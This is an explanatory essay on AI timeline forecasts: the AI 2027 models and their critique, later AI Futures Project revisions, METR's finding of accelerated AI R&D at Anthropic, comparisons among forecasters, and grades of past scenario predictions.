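As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months, ten times the first doubling time. Infinitely many doublings fit into that period, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon on a definite date before the end of 2029.

| Doublings | Time horizon reached | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
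|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 months | 18.4 months |
| 10 | 256 hours | 45 months | 29.3 months |
| 20 | 262,144 hours | 90 months | 39.5 months |
| 40 | about 275 billion hours | 180 months | 44.3 months |

The first five doublings take about the same time on both curves, so the curves are hard to tell apart from early data. They diverge widely later. On the superexponential curve, the last twenty doublings in the table take less than five months in total, so the choice of target hardly affects the predicted date.

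The AI Futures Project prefers a superexponential trend because, if AI eventually does better than people on tasks of every length, no task is long enough to mark the limit of its ability. Its time horizon would then be infinite. This argument works if the horizon is defined by comparing AI with people. METR's definition instead uses the AI's own success rate, and an AI that beats every human could still fail most thousand-year projects, so its horizon would be finite. The *AI 2027* forecasters recognised this problem.

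Past data have not settled which curve the trend follows. METR tested straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic curves on models released between 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better than the others. But the hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a finite date, is only one of many superexponential curves, so its poor fit does not rule out the rest.

### The AI 2027 timelines model and its critic

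The *AI 2027* model had two versions. In the simpler one, each forecaster chose the 80% time horizon that would correspond to a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months and Lifland ten years. Each gave about 40% probability to exponential growth, about 40% to the superexponential curve, and the rest to slower growth. They drew the other inputs at random from ranges, ran the simulation many times, and added a few months for the new system to become cheap enough to use widely.

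The choice of curve mattered more than the choice of target. If a month has 167 working hours, Jurkovic's target is ten doublings above 15 minutes and Lifland's is about sixteen. Those six extra doublings take more than two years on the exponential curve but less than eight months on the superexponential curve.

The model then applied "intermediate speedups" to represent AI helping with AI research. At the start, algorithmic research ran about 1.1 times as fast as in 2024, and this multiplier rose as the simulated AI approached the superhuman coder level. The speedups applied to every curve, so even the curve labelled exponential grew faster than exponentially.

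The forecasters preferred the second version, called "benchmarks and gaps". It started from the predicted date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR. It then made another time-horizon forecast, with a lower target, and added time for five further gaps between doing well on a benchmark and doing the real job.

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, examined the code in detail and criticised it in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main objection was to the superexponential curve. The forecasters had given no range for the 10% figure, though it was one of the most influential numbers in the model, and the date at which the curve reached infinity did not depend on how capable AI was at the start. When a Reddit user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which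 removes about 36 doublings of progress, the simulations still gave a median date of 2035.

titotal fitted two superexponential curves to METR's eleven data points to show how weakly the data constrain forecasts. Both fitted well, but one curve reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a horizon of only a few months. A model with many more adjustable parameters would allow an even wider range of forecasts that fit the past data.

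When titotal ran the speedups backwards, they also implied that AI research was going 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. The forecasters had set the present multiplier correctly, but hadn't noticed that their equation gave past values well below 1.

Other objections concerned the presentation. The write-up included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but instead of its result, the simulations used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. A graph that Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had shared as a guide to *AI 2027*'s prediction did not come from the model.

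Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, and agreed with part of it. One original argument for superexponential growth was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to delete the argument. Lifland also compared the graph with actual simulations, accepted that it did not represent them, and promised to clarify how the RE-Bench dates had been chosen. The group had posted a revised model on 8 June that added uncertainty to the 10% figure and modelled speedups more elaborately, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

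The group also argued more generally that the time-horizon version was a simplification and that "benchmarks and gaps" was the better model. This defence was weak, because "benchmarks and gaps" contained the same kind of time-horizon forecast and the same speedups. Lifland continued to disagree with titotal about method. After finding the hand-chosen RE-Bench dates in one of the write-up's tables, titotal withdrew an accusation that the write-up had concealed them and apologised.

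Titotal's warning that the recent faster pace of doubling might be temporary looks weaker now. METR had found a doubling time of seven months for 2019–2025 but only 3.5 months for 2024–2025, and its figure for November 2026 is still close to the faster rate. The criticism of the speedups has held up better. When the group replaced the model in December 2025, its forecasts for full coding automation moved three to five years later, largely because it had reconsidered how much AI would speed up research before then. Lifland had expected errors of some kind, and his own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the old model's December 2028.

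### From coding to research taste to takeoff

The replacement, the AI Futures Model, tracks effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Ten times the computing power with software ten times as efficient gives a hundred times the effective compute. The model simulates the growth of training compute and software efficiency over time, along with the number of researchers and the computing power available for experiments.

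The model's first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The forecasters originally set the amount of effective compute this requires by extrapolating METR's time horizon, but they can now use uplift or revenue instead. As the simulated AI improves, it takes over more of the coding, which lets researchers run experiments sooner and improve the software faster. But experiments also need computers, so even if programming took no time, a company could soon be waiting for hardware. The forecasters also expect growth in chips, investment and staff to slow at some point, which delays the Automated Coder.

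In the second stage, AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's. How long this takes depends on how good its taste is when coding is automated and how quickly it improves. Better taste makes each experiment more useful, so it matters most when experiments are scarce.

Two opposing effects determine the speed of the third stage, takeoff. Software becomes harder to improve as the easy ideas run out, but better AI has better research taste, meaning that it chooses better experiments. Suppose that every doubling of effective compute raises the research effort needed for the next improvement by 41%, and that better taste raises the value of the research by 52%. Each doubling then takes about 7% less time than the one before, until progress nears physical limits. If the percentages were swapped, the doublings would slow down and further progress would depend more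 on new hardware. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 38% chance that improvements in taste alone would keep the acceleration going. The fastest simulated takeoffs last a few months, while in other simulations the intelligence explosion fizzles out. In August 2026 the group made the fastest takeoffs less likely by including the time needed to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms.

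The forecasters combine the model's date with their own judgment. In December 2025, Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder. Lifland moved this to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo had expected an earlier date than the model gave and mostly deferred to the model, but still gave some weight to a feeling that the milestone could not be more than five years away. Some of the model's inputs come from data, and the others are guesses.

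### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa of METR found that changing one of them could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, an assumption titotal had already criticized in the older model. Kwa doubted that anyone could measure the parameter well enough, because the time horizon is so loosely defined.

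In February 2026 Kwa published a model with eight parameters, which had taken about 15 hours to build and write up. It leaves out time horizons and research taste and follows the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Automated tasks are so fast that they take practically no time, so the remaining human tasks set the pace. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering:

speedup of research labour = 1 ÷ (1 − automated share)

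Automating half of the tasks doubles the speed, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Research as a whole speeds up much less, because experiments still need computing power. With one plausible setting, a hundredfold increase in effective labour raises research output only 2.5 times.

The automated share of tasks rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and never quite reaches 100%. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of tasks in January 2026, and that going from 50% to 73% would take between 4.5 and 67 times more effective compute. Software was becoming five times as efficient each year and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, going from 50% to 73% would take between seven and twenty months.

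A rough calculation with the middle of these ranges gives 99% automation in late 2031. The full simulation also includes automation speeding up software progress, and diminishing returns and slower growth in computing power after 2029 holding it back. Its median date is 2032. In most runs, AI research produces 300 to 3,000 times as much by 2035 as it did at the start.

Kwa deliberately made cautious assumptions. The model has no superexponential growth in capability, no full automation, and no way to replace a task that AI can't do with one that it can. The predicted date depends mainly on how quickly greater capability leads to more automation, and on how fast software gets harder to improve. The balance between labour and computing power makes little difference, because both grow quickly.

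Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. That exception is large, because the wall would include a slowdown in computing power and staff around 2030 with no major breakthrough and no new way to turn money into better AI, which is roughly what many sceptics expect. Kwa took the simple model's basic structure from the AI Futures Model and its inputs from other forecasting models and from asking around, so its result is only partly independent support for the larger model. Kwa also could not easily test the simple model on the past, because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

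## Why does the predicted year keep changing?

In its main updates, the AI Futures Project moved its dates later once, in December 2025, and earlier three times in 2026. The milestone also changed, so only rows with the same milestone are directly comparable.

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI (Kokotajlo); superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 | Starting point |
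| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New forecasting methods |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | About the end of 2028 | About 2030 | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's findings at Anthropic |

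Kokotajlo's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved more than a year earlier between August and November, and Lifland's moved by about three years. Kokotajlo's headline years don't show this change because both were 2027, even though a Superhuman AI Researcher is the harder of the two milestones they referred to.

### From 2027 to 2032 and back

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was close to the years its authors thought most likely (their modes). In the discussion thread *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of them explained that the story ran faster than their medians, but that most of their modes were around 2027 or 2028. Astral Codex Ten's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

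A reply in the thread pointed out that writing a story by choosing the most likely next event at each step tends to produce a date that is too early, even as an estimate of the most likely date. As an invented example, suppose a project has two steps, each with a 40% chance of taking one month, a 30% chance of taking two and a 30% chance of taking three. One month is the most likely length for each step, so in the story the project takes two months. But the most likely total is four months, with a 33% chance, compared with 16% for two. Three combinations of step lengths add up to four months, and only one adds up to two.

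AI Futures Project reported that improvements to its model influenced its December 2025 revision more than all the evidence that had arrived since April. Lifland's new date for automated coding was more than two years later than his previous one, even though the new milestone was slightly easier to reach.

New data can move a date just as far, even if the model stays the same. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier simulation of AI speeding up AI research, originally gave 2040 for AGI. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and with updated figures the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

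Much of the change in predicted dates in April 2026 came from new data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) added three newly tested AI models to the time-horizon trend and switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. If ten doublings remain, going from 5.5 months to 4 moves the predicted date 15 months earlier.

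Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. On a plain exponential curve, that removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. He made this change because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. No measurement showed that one year was the right target, so this part of the revision reflected his judgement rather than data. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved from early 2032, slightly earlier than his December figure, to mid-2030.

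The August changes were smaller. The group added its forecasts based on coding uplift and revenue, and Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because events seemed to be unfolding at about three-quarters of the pace in *AI 2027*. Brendan Halstead published a forecast for the first time, choosing January 2029. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

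The ranges around these dates were wide. Lifland and colleagues gave 10th and 90th percentiles of January 2027 and April 2030 for Kokotajlo, and June 2027 and October 2070 for Lifland. Although their medians were only about two years apart, Lifland thought there was a 10% chance that the milestone was more than 40 years away.

In August, the group also switched to dates that assume no deliberate slowdown. Some of the forecasters had already assumed this, although the group's supplementary material implied otherwise. Later forecasts are therefore easier to compare with each other but harder to compare with earlier ones.

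When a forecast assumes no slowdown, readers who want to know what will actually happen have to account for the chance of one. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a milestone in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would rule it out, the overall chance is 45%. A new treaty or law could lower the overall chance by making a slowdown more likely, while the published forecast stays at 60%.

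### METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic

The November revision followed an investigation of Anthropic. The company has a policy threshold for AI that helps it make two years of progress in one, and in August 2026 it reported that its models had not reached that threshold. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic invited METR to examine that claim. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Four METR researchers worked with internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees.

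METR published its findings on 5 November, and Zvi quotes them at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number, to compare how fast that number rose before and after October 2025. It rose 1.9 times as fast afterwards (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all its evidence, METR estimated the acceleration at about twofold, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

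The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's analysis included three unreleased systems that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for an earlier release had given a speedup of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because of the newer models.

The acceleration was easier to measure than to explain. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to increase its training compute faster. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it had lasted. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speedup.

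The timing supports this, because the acceleration began around when Anthropic's model Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a company index in which the share of research and development work that AI "leads" rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. AI leads a task if it does most of the work from a general instruction, under human oversight. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speedup does not carry over to a whole company.

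The philosopher Toby Ord questioned the trend line because one of the models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and such runs tend to bring a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for the jump, he found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were the only part Anthropic had allowed it to publish. METR also repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, tests and sets of models, and almost every version gave a figure near two.

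The comparison may also overstate the acceleration. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so messier work may not have sped up as much. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look faster than it was. Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones, perhaps because it was catching up.

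Progress can also accelerate without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found that three of four public measures had sped up since 2023 rather than following a straight line. The best explanation was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. They brought a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep. But METR's comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, already included the first reasoning models, so they do not obviously explain a second acceleration after October 2025.

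### From a speedup to 2027

The AI Futures Project attributed to AI 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's 1.9, or 0.72, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, the chance of at least that large a speedup by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speedup was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. A company would have to make its employees far more than 1.7 times as productive to speed up overall progress that much, because experiments also need computing power.

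The group then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a speedup of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
| Continue the recent rate of progress towards top human research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much research speedup each point on the capabilities index adds | July or December 2027 |
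| Extrapolate how much of Anthropic's research work AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolate the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The first date deserves the least trust because it comes from a small group of simulations that were very unlikely under the model. In a typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The predicted date moved later when the forecasters also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May, because this meant the speedup had been growing more slowly than in most of those simulations.

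The other methods do not depend on the old model, but several rely on data from Anthropic. If the company's index overstates progress or its staff overrate their productivity, more than one date will be too early. The group tried to find out why its model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. It published quickly because it considered the subject urgent, and warned that there might be errors.

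Much therefore depends on whether METR's estimate is right. With Ord's figure of 1.4, and still assuming that AI causes 80% of the acceleration, AI would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.3. That would hardly have surprised Ryan Greenblatt, who Zvi reports had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Greenblatt instead accepted METR's result, admitted being seriously wrong, and moved substantially towards expecting superintelligence within one or two years.

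### What outsiders could not see

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the redactions. McCandlish accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would have risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". This is a reasonable concern, especially if the findings are correct. It also means that companies will probably be least willing to publish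 the strongest evidence for rapid AI progress.

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's researchers had some doubts and disagreements about the data. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free access to their models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. One sceptic of the intelligence explosion thought the report was missing too much. Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better evidence.

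Six months earlier, in May, METR (2026) had itself complained about thin evidence in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that a staff survey central to the company's argument revealed little about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys.

Access has since improved. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, equipment and access to internal systems. They can publish their assessments without prior approval, though Anthropic can still redact customer data and some technical details. An arrangement like this could replace occasional large disclosures with more regular ones.

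Hidden data also affects when forecasts change. METR estimates that the acceleration began around October 2025, before the AI Futures Project moved its dates later. Zvi notes that a jump at Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate, could also explain the results from public models alone. In a single week, outsiders learned about a year of faster progress, so their forecasts moved abruptly even though Anthropic's progress had not changed abruptly.

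In April, Kokotajlo and his colleagues noted that some AI company researchers were standing by predictions that automated research would arrive sooner than the group expected. The group gave these claims only a little weight because many other researchers expected it later. The claims look more plausible now, but outsiders couldn't tell then whether the researchers making them had seen strong evidence or were simply optimistic about their own work.

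### How far apart other forecasters are

The AI Futures Project's dates are early even among people who take the subject seriously. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of Google DeepMind, gave much earlier dates in remarks reported by the Free Press Journal and Digg. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained why he changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. He also published a debate in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave a forecast.

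| Forecaster | Date in 2026 | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| Its superforecasters | April–May | Same | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| Hassabis | October | AGI, with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
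| Patel | November | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | November | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Legg | November | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Erdil | November | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November | Full automation | Median 2040 |

Some of these gaps exist because the forecasts are about different events. Legg uses "Minimal AGI" for a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, whereas the panel's AI has to beat nine out of ten professionals in every office occupation. A single occupation that is hard to automate would be enough to delay the panel's event for years. Someone could expect Legg's event in 2027 and full automation in 2040 without contradiction.

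Other forecasts differ because they were made at different times. The panel answered before METR's report and before AI's most striking results in mathematics, which were a major reason for Patel's change of mind. Earlier in the year, Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade.

But Erdil and Patel disagreed even though they spoke in the same month about similar levels of ability. People who had studied METR's report closely also disagreed. Shlegeris gave about a one-in-three chance that AI companies would build superintelligence within a year. Zvi thought a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was somewhat less likely than not, and that others went too far in treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline. Naam used OpenAI's and Google's records of real work to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks were already far too optimistic.

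The wording of a question can also change the forecast. In the 2023 survey that AI Futures Project cites, AI academics gave very different answers depending on whether they were asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or in what year it would reach a given probability. Someone whose views haven't changed can therefore seem to have changed their mind between surveys if the question was worded differently.

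### Noise or learning?

A sceptic can take these changes as evidence that the dates are worthless, since a group that says 2027, then 2032, then 2027 again gives little reason to act on any of them. Forecasters reply that new evidence should change a forecast, and that refusing to revise would be worse. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040, while Legg has expected it in the late 2020s since about 2000. A forecast that stays the same may be good, but the lack of change doesn't prove that it is.

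A better test comes from probability theory, which implies that a forecaster's possible revisions, weighted by their likelihood, should average out to zero. Suppose you give an event a 40% chance, and you think a report due next month has a one-in-three chance of raising your estimate to 70% and a two-in-three chance of lowering it to 25%. The weighted average is 40%, so your forecast is consistent. If the average were 50%, you should move to 50% today.

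A forecaster's revisions should also not be too large in total. If a forecaster starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer, the squares of the changes should add up to 0.25 on average. Going straight from 50% to certainty gives 0.5² = 0.25. Going from 50% to 20%, then to 80%, then back to 20% already gives 0.81. One such record could be bad luck, but a forecaster with totals like this on many questions would be reacting to noise.

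This test requires the probability of the same event by the same date in every update, with the same assumptions about slowdowns. Medians are a poor substitute because they move even when there is no news. The invented forecast used earlier to explain medians gave a 26% chance of arrival by the end of 2028 and a median at the end of 2032. If transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2028, the forecaster has to spread all the probability over later years, and the median moves to the middle of 2039. An observer might think the forecaster had become less confident in AI progress, but the median moved only because two years had passed without arrival.

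Median forecasts, then, tend to move later as time passes without transformative AI arriving. The AI Futures Project instead moved its forecasts earlier three times in 2026. Three moves in the same direction are weak evidence by themselves, since three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four. But they fit a wider pattern of people who follow AI closely underestimating it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR forecaster notes that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Zvi complains that many of November's revisions corrected a failure to revise earlier. If so, the forecasters were reacting too slowly to real evidence rather than overreacting to noise.

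The December revision is harder to defend. The group moved its date by years mainly because it had found better ways to model the same world, so its earlier forecast had depended heavily on assumptions it later abandoned. The August update has a similar weakness. Its three methods agreed, which reassured the forecasters, but three months later METR reported an acceleration that was very unlikely under their model.

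The forecasts may still have value despite the changing dates. The group published its reasons, moved its dates both earlier and later, and always gave ranges that included a serious chance of early arrival. In December, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was 2032, but he still gave a 10% chance of one by mid-2027. A government that prepared only for 2032 would have ignored that earlier possibility.

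It also helps if forecasters say in advance what would change their minds, because readers can then check later revisions against what they said. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* did this for a claim from Anthropic's staff survey. It counted the gain as fourfold only if the company would be as happy with its current AI as with no AI and staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The author thought such a gain very unlikely, but would have radically shortened the forecast if convinced it was real.

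New findings that point to later dates would be a useful test of whether the AI Futures Project learns from evidence. If METR finds that Anthropic's progress has slowed to 1.3 times its old rate, or that Ord was right about the jump at Mythos, the group should move its dates later about as readily as it moved them earlier in November. If METR instead finds that the acceleration has continued, the group should become more confident of 2027 and narrow its range. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecast will have missed, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development or a company has one that it has not disclosed.

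## How accurate have AI scenarios been?

Besides its main dates, a scenario contains dozens of smaller predictions about products, revenue, politics and test scores. Readers can check many of these long before the main event is due. By late 2026, outsiders and the authors had graded several scenarios.

### What 2026 Looks Like

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He used the same method as for *AI 2027*, writing each year as a plausible continuation of the one before. In an early chapter, people pay to talk to chatbots for fun, though the chatbots aren't much use for anything important. People dream of assistants that could go online and buy them a USB stick, and such assistants arrive in the 2026 chapter.

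Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with Kokotajlo and called its predictions "frighteningly accurate". Kokotajlo had expected excitement about AI to build through 2023, with training runs costing over $100 million and enough revenue that year to pay for them. OpenAI ended 2023 with annualised revenue of about $2 billion. He predicted American restrictions on selling chips to China for 2024, but they began in 2022. For 2025, he predicted that developers would lose interest in simply making models bigger and instead let them run for longer before answering, in "bureaucracies" where several copies call on each other and check each other's work. Reasoning models and today's agent systems fit this description well. Kokotajlo says he reached his predictions by asking what the obvious next use of existing technology was, and that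 he was somewhat lucky with the exact years.

His wrong predictions were just as specific. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but new factories opened late and the shortage got worse. He expected no substantially bigger models that year, but companies trained some. He thought developers would produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. An AI called Cicero played Diplomacy well as early as 2022, but useful agents came from training on maths, coding and web research problems.

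The essay's largest error was its prediction that AI propaganda and censorship would become so effective that by 2026 American liberals and conservatives would use entirely separate technology. Kokotajlo told Collier that he was probably wrong about this, but that covert influence might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. That is possible, but no one could show that a prediction of unnoticed influence was wrong.

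An outside reader graded every prediction for 2022–2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

| Grade | For 2022 | For 2023 | For 2024 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Partly right or ambiguous | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All grades | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

The post's totals are 8 partly right and 6 wrong, but its yearly figures add up to 9 and 7. The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. Such a decline is normal when each year of a story builds on the last.

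It is hard to know whether 19 out of 35 is good, because there is little to compare it with. Kokotajlo anticipated this in the essay and challenged anyone who later held its errors against him to produce an equally detailed account of their own, written in 2021, that had turned out more accurate.

### Grading AI 2027

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an early review of the *AI 2027* scenario, found that essentially everything predicted for August 2025 had happened by the end of September. A one-month delay after about six months means that events moved at a little over 80% of the predicted pace. According to the post, these predictions were the easiest to verify.

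AI Futures Project gave its own scenario a lower grade in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) assigns each numerical prediction a pace, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means that events are moving half as fast as in the scenario. Averages across the categories were between 58% and 66%, which the group summarised as roughly 65%.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
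|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon | The path of a typical model run that fits the story | 104% of the predicted pace |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Speedup of AI software research due to AI (uplift) | 1.9x by the end of 2026 | Far behind pace |
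| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

The SWE-bench miss was larger than it looks, because the best score was already 72% when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted a gain of 13 percentage points in a few months, and the actual gain was 2.5. On computing power, the group's best guess was that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The group could not rule one out because companies disclose so little about training.

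Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland put uplift at only 17% of the predicted pace, largely because their starting estimate had been too high. After *AI 2027* came out, METR published a randomised trial in which open-source developers took longer when they could use AI tools. AI Futures Project then lowered its estimate of uplift for early 2025, and its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original figure for the beginning. If forecasters think AI makes research 10% faster when the true figure is zero, and the speedup then rises to 10% over the following year, they will measure no progress on their original scale. The group therefore said its grade was arguably too harsh.

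The time-horizon grade depends on what counts as the prediction. Progress matched the model's typical path, but was only 66% as fast as in the graph that Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had shared, which contained an error. Comparing progress with the typical path is a fair test of the model, but the graph is a better test of what the group told the public, because far more people would have looked at it than run the code.

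The score also depended on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged within each category first to keep these from dominating. A simple average of all 15 would have given a higher score, 75%, and their median was 84%. Averaging by category was reasonable, but it gave uplift, a single uncertain estimate, the weight of a whole category.

The group judged that most of the non-numerical predictions were on pace. In the story's mid-2025 chapter, companies advertise personal assistants that can order a burrito, but few people use them, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had a similar reception that July. The race between American companies was much closer than in the story, with the leader zero to two months ahead instead of three to nine. The smaller lead matters because, later in the story, one company is so far ahead that a small committee can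 decide whether to continue.

By July 2026 the group thought the pace was closer to 75%, and in August AI Futures Project gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. Some of the rise came from removing the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, which had scored poorly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Dropping expired predictions makes sense when estimating how fast AI is moving now, but it means the August figure overstates how accurate the predictions have been. The February figure is the better measure of accuracy for 2025.

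The scenario's mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate than the earlier ones. In it, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority. The authors found no sign of this, although the story's six-month gap between Chinese and American models was close to the seven months they measured. OpenBrain's security in the story is good enough to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, but the authors thought that Anthropic and OpenAI fell short of that level because neither was secure against its own AI agents. They considered their prediction about public attention to AI their biggest error, since the survey they had chosen to track it showed no increase, though they suspected, perhaps correctly, that the survey was a bad measure.

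### From a pace to a date

The AI Futures Project also uses these grades to forecast. It counts the months from April 2025, when the scenario came out, to an event in the story, and divides by the pace. In the story, AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027, which are 21 and 32 months after April 2025. At 65% of the story's pace, these become about 32 and 49 months, so the same progress would take place between December 2027 and May 2029.

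| Pace | An event in January 2027 moves to | An event in December 2027 moves to |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

The 65% and 84% rows come from the same February data, so the choice of average alone moves the scenario's ending by 11 months.

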